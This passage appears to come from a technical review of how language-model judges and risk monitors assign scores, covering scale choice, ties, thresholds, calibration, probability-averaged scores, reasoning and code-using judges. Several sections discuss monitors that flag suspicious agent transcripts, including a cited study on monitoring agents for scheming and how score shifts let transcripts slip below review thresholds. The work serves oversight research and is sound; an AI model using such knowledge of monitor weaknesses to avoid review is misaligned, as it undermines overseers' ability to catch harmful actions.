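Kendall's τ_b, a common measure of agreement, can hide the problem. Suppose the correct order is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. It gets two of the three pairs right and ties the third. τ_a gives no credit for the tie, so it is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. τ_b adjusts for the tie and is 2/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82, although a system using this judge to choose between a and b would choose wrongly half the time. Accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the three judges by τ_b, but the worst for two of the three by τ_a.

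The researchers also tested whether the format affects models trained on data selected with the scores. They used DeepSeek's scores to select training data and trained 66 small models, including some on randomly selected data for comparison. Several formats clearly beat random selection, but the researchers detected no difference between the formats, even though the selected data differed largely from one format to another. When they kept the top tenth, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples.

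The formats may still differ in quality, because the experiment could reliably detect only win-rate differences of at least about 3 to 5 percentage points. Models trained on accept-or-reject data did worse than those trained on 1–5 data in all 12 comparisons, and worse than those trained on 0–100 data in 11 of 12. These comparisons reuse the same trained models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments. The judges always gave their single most likely score, and averaging over the scores they might have given would break many of the ties.

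### Round numbers and unusual ranges

Models also tend to give round numbers when they rate their own confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions. That value alone adds 0.684² ≈ 0.47 to Σp², so the model had at most about 2.1 effective levels (1/Σp²).

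The models adapted poorly to unfamiliar ranges. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of reports were still multiples of five. When it ran from 60 to 100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports were clearly outside the range.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of scale affects a model's scores. They had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and then score its own answers on thirteen scales, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with the scores on a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the scores on the other twelve scales differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

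Rounding can't explain score changes of more than 10 points, because whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion and the nearest one is never more than 10 points away. Some of the changes could still be ordinary variation between two runs of the same judge.

The 14.2% figure includes some unusual scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48. On the ordinary 0–100 scale, 244 of the 2,284 scores (10.7%) changed by more than 10 points. The share was 5% for a set of maths problems but 24% for a test of whether answers follow detailed instructions. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, scores changed more often on tasks that required judgment than on tasks with a checkable answer (19.9% against 11.8%, averaged over the scales). Most risk scores also depend on judgment, so they may be less stable too.

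The most unusual scales help explain why scores change from one scale to another. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 79% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, given 58.5% of the time. After conversion, 7.0 becomes (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, or 80 points, so many answers that had earned 100 points now earned 80. The judge apparently chose 7.0 over the maximum of 7.2 because 7.0 is a round number.

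Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped more with maths than with open-ended requests, where it is less clear what deserves full marks. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this instruction cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% for maths, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended requests.

Judges also differ in how much the scale affects them. Between the 0–5 scale and the 0.74–1.48 scale, 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 88% of Gemma-3-4B's. Yet Gemma-3-4B would still score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. A judge can therefore rank answers fairly well even when its scores depend heavily on the scale.

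### Whether a finer scale is better

Findings differ on whether fine or coarse scales are better. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. They compared the average student score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

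This isn't good evidence for coarse scales. The middle scale did worst, and raters could use fractions on all three, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers but not how many levels a scale could hold. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–100 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for rating answers to open-ended questions.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a small advantage for finer scales. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the models' scores with average human ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. After conversion to that scale, scores given on 0–1 and 0–100 scales differed from the human averages by 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.55 for scores given on scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

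Much of this difference may come from how the experiment was set up. Average human ratings include fractions, while the two coarser scales asked for whole numbers. Even a judge that knew the human average exactly would be off by about 0.25 points after rounding. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale also rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Changing the scale alone could shift a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points, but with the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the typical shift was 0.07.

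Dai and Wang found that all seven models they tested (the original six and a smaller one) separated their right answers from their wrong ones better when they reported confidence on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–5 or 0–100 scale. On a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects everything the model could know about its accuracy, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 with the 0–5 scale, 0.95 with 0–20 and 0.92 with 0–100.

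The calculation may have put the coarse scale at a disadvantage. A report counted as "high confidence" if its score was above a cutoff, such as 90% of the maximum. On a 0–5 scale only a 5 is above that cutoff, while on a 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 are. A different cutoff could narrow the gap.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by what the score is for:

| Aim | Scale with the best support | Evidence |
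|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response or ranking cases for review | 0–100 | Fewest ties among separately rated formats in Gondara and colleagues |
| Matching people's scores | No clear winner | 0–5 in Li and colleagues, 0–1 and 0–100 in Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
| Separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones | 0–20 | Dai and Wang |
| Comparing new scores with old ones | The scale used before | Scores moved with the scale in Kim and colleagues |

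None of these studies tested a monitor reading an agent's log. A company choosing a scale for such a monitor would do better to try two or three on its own transcripts than to adopt the scale that performed best in a study of essays or quiz questions.

### Severity and compression

Two judges can rank responses about equally well and still give very different scores, because one is stricter. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then compared twelve judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, which graders mark from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56. But the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of gap, which was also true for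 the models' time estimates.

The study also used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each scored. Their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference, but on a fairer measure the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

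The judges' scores also looked compressed. On the Brazilian essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern would appear even if the judges didn't compress scores, because human scores contain errors. Some essays are in the top fifth partly because a grader was generous, and a second grader would tend to score them lower.

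Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by grouping them by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. Clear compression remained in two of the four sets of essays. It was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth, where the judges were relatively generous to the better essays. Judges therefore compress scores in some settings, but a company can't assume that its own judge does.

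Severity matters most when a score decides something. If the pass mark were 600 points, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human score but failed on the score from Nova Lite, a strict judge. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the average difference and correct for it. This cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong. Adding a constant corrects the average, but not compression or disagreements about particular essays.

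Averaging several scores from the same judge doesn't help much either. Most of the judges were already fairly consistent from one call to the next, so averaging mainly makes the score more stable without removing its bias.

A newer version of a judge can score more or less harshly than the one it replaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched would have seen scores drop sharply even if its essays were no worse. An equivalent shift on a 0–10 suspicion scale would lower a transcript's score from 7.5 to 6.2, and a company that reviews only transcripts scoring 7 or more would no longer review it. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

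### Thresholds and ties

An overseer's score often triggers an action once it reaches a threshold. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots misuse stored memories about their users, had a judge score the severity of each problem from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as a failure. A five-level scale allows only four thresholds that could separate any cases.

Having few levels makes it hard to control false alarms. Suppose a company tests a monitor on 1,000 harmless transcripts. It gives 10 of them a score of 0.8, 60 a score of 0.7, and the rest lower scores. The company wants false alarms on no more than 3% of harmless transcripts:

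- Flagging scores of 0.8 or more gives 10 false alarms, a rate of 1%.
- Flagging scores of 0.7 or more gives 70 false alarms, a rate of 7%.

No threshold sends exactly 3% of transcripts for review. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.75 excludes all 60 transcripts that scored 0.7 and no others. The company has to accept reviewing 1%, even if that means missing harmful transcripts it had the capacity to review.

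Suppose the company also tests 100 harmful transcripts, of which 40 score 0.8 and 30 score 0.7. The monitor catches 40% of them at the higher threshold and 70% at the lower one. The company could instead flag everything at 0.8 and a random third of the transcripts at 0.7. This would give 10 + 20 = 30 false alarms, exactly 3%, and catch 40 + 10 = 50% of the harmful transcripts on average. But then some transcripts would be reviewed and others with the same score would not, purely by chance. A better solution would be a second test that separates the transcripts at 0.7.

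This also helps explain why the ten-point suspicion scale in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* worked better than a yes-or-no answer when few false alarms were allowed. A yes-or-no monitor has only one useful false-alarm rate, so if that rate is too high, there is no stricter setting.

The measured rates are uncertain too. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 transcripts, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

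A company can choose a threshold to limit missed problems instead of false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) presents a method for doing this, but its false-alarm rate was high when it was set to allow few misses.

If reviewers have time for a fixed number of cases, the company doesn't need a threshold at all. It can rank the cases and review from the top until time runs out. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, analyse this approach for finding wrong answers. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would change nothing. If several cases tie at the last available place, they choose among them at random. They also show how the error rate among unreviewed answers depends on the share of errors the review catches:

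remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)

If 10% of answers are wrong and reviewing 5% of them catches 30% of the errors, the error rate among the rest is 0.10 × 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 7.4%. The share of errors caught at this review budget matters more than overall ranking quality. In one test, Gulati and Wunder compared a judge's score with a probe of the judge's internal state. They found no clear difference in overall ranking quality, but when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

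### From a risk score to a probability

A risk score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm only if the score has been calibrated. In the example above, 60 harmless and 30 harmful transcripts scored 0.7, so 30 out of 90, or 33%, were harmful, which is less than half of 70%. At 0.8, 40 out of 50 were harmful, or 80%, which happened to match the score.

Measured calibration is often poor. On the questions where Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its confidence as 100, Dai and Wang found that it was right only 79% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it reported 95. To summarise such gaps, researchers group the answers by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

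calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Gemini's reports of 100 account for about 0.14 (0.684 × |0.79 − 1.00|) of its total error of 0.15. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' risk scores were often on the wrong absolute scale even when they ranked cases well. Such scores are still useful for deciding what to review first, but not for calculating how much harm to expect.

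A company relies on calibration whenever it treats a threshold as a limit on risk. Suppose it reviews only transcripts that score 0.1 or more, on the assumption that at most 10% of the others are harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) shows what the actual risk among those others is:

actual risk = average score + average of (true rate − score)

Both averages are over the cases below the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the second term is zero and the risk can't exceed 10%. But if the average score is 0.06 and the true rate is on average 0.09 higher, the actual risk is 15%. A stricter threshold on the same scores won't guarantee a safe level unless someone checks the results against known cases.

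To calibrate a score, a developer collects cases with known outcomes and fits a rule that converts each score into an observed frequency. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable values. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any pattern of steps that never goes down. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when judges produced only a few distinct scores, as is usual with round numbers, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default. *NEXUS* (2026), a system that checks an AI agent's plans before the agent acts, also uses Platt scaling, because its developers had few cases to calibrate on. Both methods made its risk scores much better calibrated.

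Calibration doesn't make a monitor better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. As *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out, standard calibration methods keep cases in the same order. Converting every 0.7 into 0.33 gives a more accurate probability, but the harmful and harmless transcripts that scored 0.7 still have the same score as each other.

Calibration can also make differences between systems look smaller. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three AI judges scored diagnoses from ten models more strictly than a panel of experts did. Isotonic regression brought the judges' average into line with the experts'. But because it raised scores that were capped at 5, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 29% to 13%. The smaller gap may be closer to what the experts would have reported.

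A calibrated score also stops being calibrated when harm becomes more or less common. The example used 100 harmful transcripts for every 1,000 harmless ones. If only 10 were harmful and the monitor worked equally well, 4 of them would score 0.8, alongside the same 10 harmless ones. The chance of harm at that score would be 4 out of 14, or 29% instead of 80%. At 0.7 it would be 3 out of 63, or about 5% instead of 33%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* makes the same point about tools that courts use to predict violence before trial. When only 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested again for a violent offence, a "high-risk" flag from a tool with typical accuracy is wrong more than half the time.

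Rare harm also makes the calibration less certain. If a developer has evidence from only 14 transcripts that scored 0.8, and 4 of them were harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 58%. Reporting it as 29% would again make a rough estimate look precise.

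## Experiments on reasoning before scoring and on averaging over possible scores

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including the scores it doesn't choose. Normally the reader sees only the score it writes. But if the probabilities are available, they can be averaged into an expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of score s, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid scores add up to 1.

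Suppose a judge scores two responses on a scale from 1 to 9. For response A, it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. For response B, it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4. If the judge writes its most likely score, both responses get a 7. The expected score is 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.4 for A and 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.6 for B, so A ranks above B.

This also works for yes-or-no verdicts. Gulati and Wunder divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", because a written verdict discards most of the information that could be used to rank the cases.

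An average can lose information too. If a monitor gives one transcript a 3 with certainty and another a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 9 with probability 0.25, both have an expected score of 3. A company looking for serious violations should probably review the second first, so it might rank transcripts by the probability of a high score instead.

### How much averaging helps

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the average of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score. The paper tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B (trained specifically as a judge) on scoring single responses, comparing pairs and ranking lists. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases.

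Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested expected scores as one of several "latent" ratings, which come from a model's probabilities or internal state instead of the score it writes. This table compares written scores on a ten-point scale with expected scores:

| Judge | Chose the preferred response, written → expected | Correlation with reference scores, written → expected | Agreement with a GPT-5-mini ranking, written → expected |
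|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

For the first three judges, averaging made it easier to choose between responses but hardly changed how well the scores matched those from people or GPT-4. This would be expected if averaging mainly breaks ties. Ties were common. On a five-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred and rejected responses the same score in about 42% of pairs.

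Averaging over possible scores made Qwen3 14B a much worse judge, even though the model contained useful information about quality. A probe of its internal state identified the preferred response 78% of the time, as did comparing its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether each response was good. A company therefore needs to test averaged scores on its own judge before relying on them.

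Expected scores also avoid the randomness of sampling. When Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges score each response ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested whether a judge's scores agree with its own direct comparisons. They counted a conflict if the lower-scoring response won the comparison, or if either the scores or the comparison gave a tie but not both. Their method has the judge score out of 100, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to a five-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. Averaging on the original five-point scale reduced them to 17.1%.

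Any way of breaking ties would produce part of this improvement. If two responses both score 4 but the judge prefers one of them in a direct comparison, that counts as a conflict. Tossing a coin would resolve half of these cases. Accuracy improved much less than consistency. The new score was closer than the old one to a human-checked reference in 52% of cases on the five-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale, where 50% would mean no difference.

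*TrustJudge* also uses probabilities to make comparisons more consistent. Judges can favour a response because of its position, so evaluators commonly compare each pair in both orders and call a tie if the results differ. *TrustJudge* instead adds up each response's probability of being better across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.70 chance of being better and B 0.20 in one order, and A 0.35 and B 0.55 in the other. The usual method would call a tie, but with the probabilities added, A wins by 1.05 to 0.75. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding the probabilities cut the share of five-response sets with contradictory results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, from 15.2% to 4.4%.

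### What reasoning does to the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi also had the judges write a chain of thought before the score. This often concentrated nearly all the probability on one score, so averaging added little. When the judges used expected scores, they did better without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 scoring cases. Small models comparing pairs of responses were an exception.

The narrowing is easy to explain. Once a judge has written that a response "has two minor errors and deserves a 7", the next token is almost certain to be 7. On another run, the same judge might have written different reasoning and ended with an 8. If z is the chain of thought, the total variation in the score s splits into two parts:

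Var(s) = E[Var(s | z)] + Var(E[s | z])

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after a particular chain of thought, and the second is how much the score varies between chains. Token probabilities read after a single chain measure only the first part, so they can make the judge look more certain than it is. Suppose 60% of chains lead to a near-certain 7 and 40% to a near-certain 8. The average over all chains is about 7.4, but any single run will give an expected score of about 7 or about 8.

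Later work found similar narrowing in reasoning models. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) had models rate the intensity of speakers' emotions in videos. Turning reasoning on raised confidence in the chosen score to nearly 1.0 in all three models that could reason (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni).

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that reasoning had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Critic-7B, a judge of responses about images. With a chain of thought, the share of scores to which it gave more than 99% probability fell from 51.4% to 25.6%, and its correlations with the reference scores rose by 5% to 13%. This judge was already overconfident without reasoning, so its distribution had more room to widen.

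### When reasoning makes a judge more accurate

Writing out the steps can make a count exact, but a quality or risk score may have no exact value. Reasoning before scoring can still uncover facts that should affect the score. It can also make a judge more confident in a score of 7 without making the score more precise.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found large benefits when small Qwen3 models chose the better of two responses. These are the results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters:

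| Type of comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With a written rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the computation. It helped most on reasoning problems, where the judge can work out which response is right, and on difficult chat, where the better response may differ only in a subtle detail. On safety comparisons, a rubric that stated what a good response should contain worked better than reasoning. Risk monitors do something similar when they check an agent's actions against a policy, so defining each risk level more clearly may help them more than a longer chain of thought.

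These results don't contradict those of Wang, Zhang and Choi, because Jayarao and colleagues tested the verdicts that models wrote, not averages over the models' probabilities, and because choosing a winner is a different task from scoring a single response.

The way a judge learned to reason may matter as well. *TrustJudge* tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. That version's scores conflicted with its own comparisons in 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

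Ordinary training teaches a judge to treat each score as a separate word, so if the correct score is 5, writing 4 counts as just as wrong as writing 1. *TRACT* (2025) describes a training method that accounts for the distance between scores and has the judge reason before scoring. In tests with two models and four datasets, the method beat all earlier methods trained on the same data.

### Repeating the whole judgment

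If most of the uncertainty lies in which chain of thought a judge writes, one way to measure it is to run the judge several times and average the scores. This takes many runs when the difference between two responses is small. In the earlier example, where the score is 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, the average of n runs has a standard error of √(0.24/n). If a difference has to be twice its standard error to count, the judge would need about 180 runs on each response to distinguish this one, which averages 7.4, from one that averages 7.3. If the judge scored without reasoning, both averages could be calculated from its token probabilities after one pass per response.

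In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models judge pairs of responses repeatedly, each time preferring one response or calling a tie. A majority vote treats a split of 5 to 4 the same as one of 9 to 0, so the researchers used a small set of labelled examples to learn how the full vote counts relate to the correct verdict.

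More runs didn't always improve a majority vote. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of responses for factual accuracy, going from 4 runs to 12 lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 45.0% to 42.4%, while the new method's rose from 53.6% to 56.6%. About 53% of the pairs were true ties, but the majority vote called a tie in only about 6% of cases. Repeating the judgment made the result more stable but didn't correct the judge's tendency to call too few ties.

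For most tasks, the gains from extra runs levelled off at about 12 runs, which still take far more compute than one. The learned correction may also stop working if someone rewrites the prompt. With three similar prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie in 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the same translation comparisons.

A company can save money by using an expensive judge only for uncertain cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cheaper judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict in a single pass, without written reasoning. If its highest probability falls below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. This works only if the cheaper judge tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. The cheaper judge was right on 92.2% of ordinary preference comparisons, against 93.1% for GPT-6, but elsewhere it trailed by 14.6 points, mainly on reasoning tasks.

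### Combining several judges' distributions

Different judges may make different mistakes, so another option is to combine them. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combined the score distributions of six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters before calculating one expected score. A small network, trained on examples with human scores, decides how much weight each judge gets for each response. The combined probability of a score is a weighted product:

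q(s) ∝ p₁(s)^w₁ · p₂(s)^w₂ · … · p₆(s)^w₆

The product method favors scores that all the judges consider possible. Suppose there are two judges, each with a weight of ½. The first gives probabilities of 0.1 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, and the second gives 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A simple average would give the 8 a probability of 0.20, but the product method gives it only about 0.03. One overconfident judge can therefore nearly veto a score, which could be a problem for judges whose distributions have narrowed after reasoning.

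The researchers measured how closely the pooled judges' ranking of responses matched the ranking by human scores. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the rank correlation was 0.383 with learned weights and 0.304 with equal weights. The best single judge for each combination reached 0.341, so weighting six judges equally was worse than using the best one alone. Across an expanded set of sixteen combinations, learned weights beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and did better in twelve. They beat fixed weights that accounted for the judges' shared errors by 0.025, a difference that could be due to chance.

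Shared errors limit what any combination can achieve. Across the original ten combinations, the errors of different judges had an average correlation of about 0.78. If m judges have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.78 and m = 6, this is about 0.82, so the typical error falls by only 10%. Six judges with independent errors would reduce it by 59%.

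Adding a good judge to a pool can make the result worse. COMET, a tool built to evaluate translations, had a correlation of 0.43 by itself on translations scored from 1 to 10. When Liu and colleagues added it to a pool of language models whose correlation had been 0.25, the combined correlation fell to 0.16.

Judges can also use the same scale differently, as the strict and lenient essay judges did. *AGORA* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability and the quality at which it moves from one score to the next. A 4 from a strict judge can then count as evidence of higher quality than a 4 from a lenient one.

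### Missing probabilities and remaining bias

Many providers don't return token probabilities, and some return only the most likely ones. For three of the models in *Counting on Thinking* (2026), the researchers could see only the top 20 tokens. Those may include every score on a five-point scale, but a 0–100 scale has 101 possible scores. If the visible scores hold 95% of the probability and average 85, the true expected score could be anywhere from 80.75 (if the missing 5% is all on 0) to 85.75 (if it is all on 100).

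Tokens and scores don't always correspond one to one. A judge can often write the same score in several ways, such as with or without a space before it, so software has to add up the probabilities of all the versions. Licht used a scale of 1 to 9 instead of 0 to 10 because most of the models had no single token for "10". On a 1–10 scale, such a model might write "1" as a complete score or as the start of "10".

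Expected scores provide much of the benefit of the full distribution. When Liu and colleagues trained their combined judge on written scores alone, its rank correlation was 0.263. Adding expected scores raised it to 0.367, and adding other summaries of the probabilities raised it only to 0.378. But a company without access to the probabilities would have to estimate expected scores by running each judge repeatedly.

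None of these methods removes a bias that affects the whole distribution. If a lenient judge shifts its whole distribution up by two points, it will report 7.4 for a response that deserves 5.4. The decimal place makes the score look more precise but doesn't reduce the error. Licht used expected scores throughout, yet in each of two datasets, all but one of the models underestimated emotional intensity more for men than for women. In recordings of parliamentary debates, the scores correlated at best moderately with people's ratings.

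A judge's probabilities may not match the distribution of human ratings either, so a probability of 0.4 for a score of 8 doesn't mean 40% of people would choose 8. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge to match that distribution, which requires several people to rate the same response. A risk score would still need calibrating against known outcomes, because people can agree on a rating and be wrong about the risk.

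## Experiments on judges that run code or add up separate verdicts

A judge that can run code can compute some of the quantities in its verdict instead of estimating them. It reads the responses, decides what needs checking and runs a short program through a tool call. Once it has the output, it either writes another program or gives its verdict. The idea goes back to *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), which introduced Themis, a reward model that could run code and search the web.

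Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. Their judge, TIR-Judge, chose response A over response B after writing a program that counted 58 Os in A and 60 in B and showed that B wasn't all in capitals.

Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, had no tool and counted in writing. It reported 23 Os in A and 20 in B, then chose B, saying B had more. It also counted an O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and its subtotals for A add up to 26, not 23.

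The program made the count exact, but the judge still had to work out what to count. If the judge had overlooked the capitals, the code would still have counted correctly, but B would have won by two Os.

### Training a judge to use code

Giving a model a code tool isn't always enough. This table shows how often three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model gave the better of two responses the higher score, when they scored each response separately:

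| What the judge assessed | Qwen3-8B without code | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero (trained to use code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 64% | 72% | 88% |
| Instructions that code can check | 57% | 34% | 78% |
| Mixed instructions | 56% | 27% | 67% |
| Programs | 55% | 46% | 61% |

With code but no extra training, Qwen3-8B got better at judging maths and worse at everything else in the table. Its 27% accuracy on mixed instructions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably gave many pairs tied scores or no valid score. When it compared the two responses directly, adding code lowered accuracy on the same test only from 61% to 53%. Syntax errors affected about 5% of its code, too little to explain the losses.

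Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. They used about 26,000 comparisons with a known better response and scored each attempt like this:

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

"Correct" is 1 if the verdict matches the known preference and 0 if it doesn't. "Clean" is 1 if the output follows the required format and any code runs without errors in at most three calls. On chat and safety questions, the judge must also avoid using code for its output to count as clean. A correct verdict earns 1 if the code works but 0.1 if it fails.

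TIR-Judge-Zero learned only from its own attempts. Another version started by imitating about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash and had similar overall accuracy.

The last column of the table combines the effect of the tool with the effect of the training. To separate them, the researchers trained another judge on the same data without letting it run code. The judge with code did better on reasoning problems and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. Comparing these two judges gives much better evidence of the tool's effect than the comparison with an untrained model.

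Stronger models may need less training of this kind. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of responses, running code raised its average accuracy on the study's main benchmark from 75% to 78% without extra training, but lowered its accuracy on RewardBench, a broader benchmark, from 93% to 90%.

### How much of the gain comes from running code

A judge with tools usually also follows a more organised procedure, which can help by itself. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a judge of maths solutions with two parts. One checks that each step follows from the one before, and the other starts from the final answer and checks that the problem supports it. Each part plans a list of checks, carries them out and gives a verdict, with up to three calls to Python.

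For each problem, the judge picked one of 32 or 128 candidate solutions. The figures show how often it picked a correct one:

| Test and number of candidates | Ordinary judge | Structured checking without code | Structured checking with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 32 | 70.6% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| MATH500, 128 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Gaokao2023, 32 | 52.2% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| Gaokao2023, 128 | 51.9% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

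With 128 candidates, structured checking provided 5.0 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 3.1 of the 5.5 gained on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions. Code added the other 1.6 points on MATH500, or eight problems out of 500. With 32 candidates on Gaokao2023, however, structured checking alone didn't help, and the whole gain came from code.

Some of the apparent benefit of structure may come from training. Before any training, the new procedure beat the ordinary judge by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023. It also used more than three times as many tokens and took 2.7 times as long.

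These results still suggest that an overseer that can't run code may do better if it first writes down what it needs to check. This takes little extra compute, and listing items similarly improved the counts in earlier experiments.

The benefit of tools also depends on the task. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added web search, code execution and a maths checker to several existing judges. The figures show how often the judges chose the correct response:

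| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
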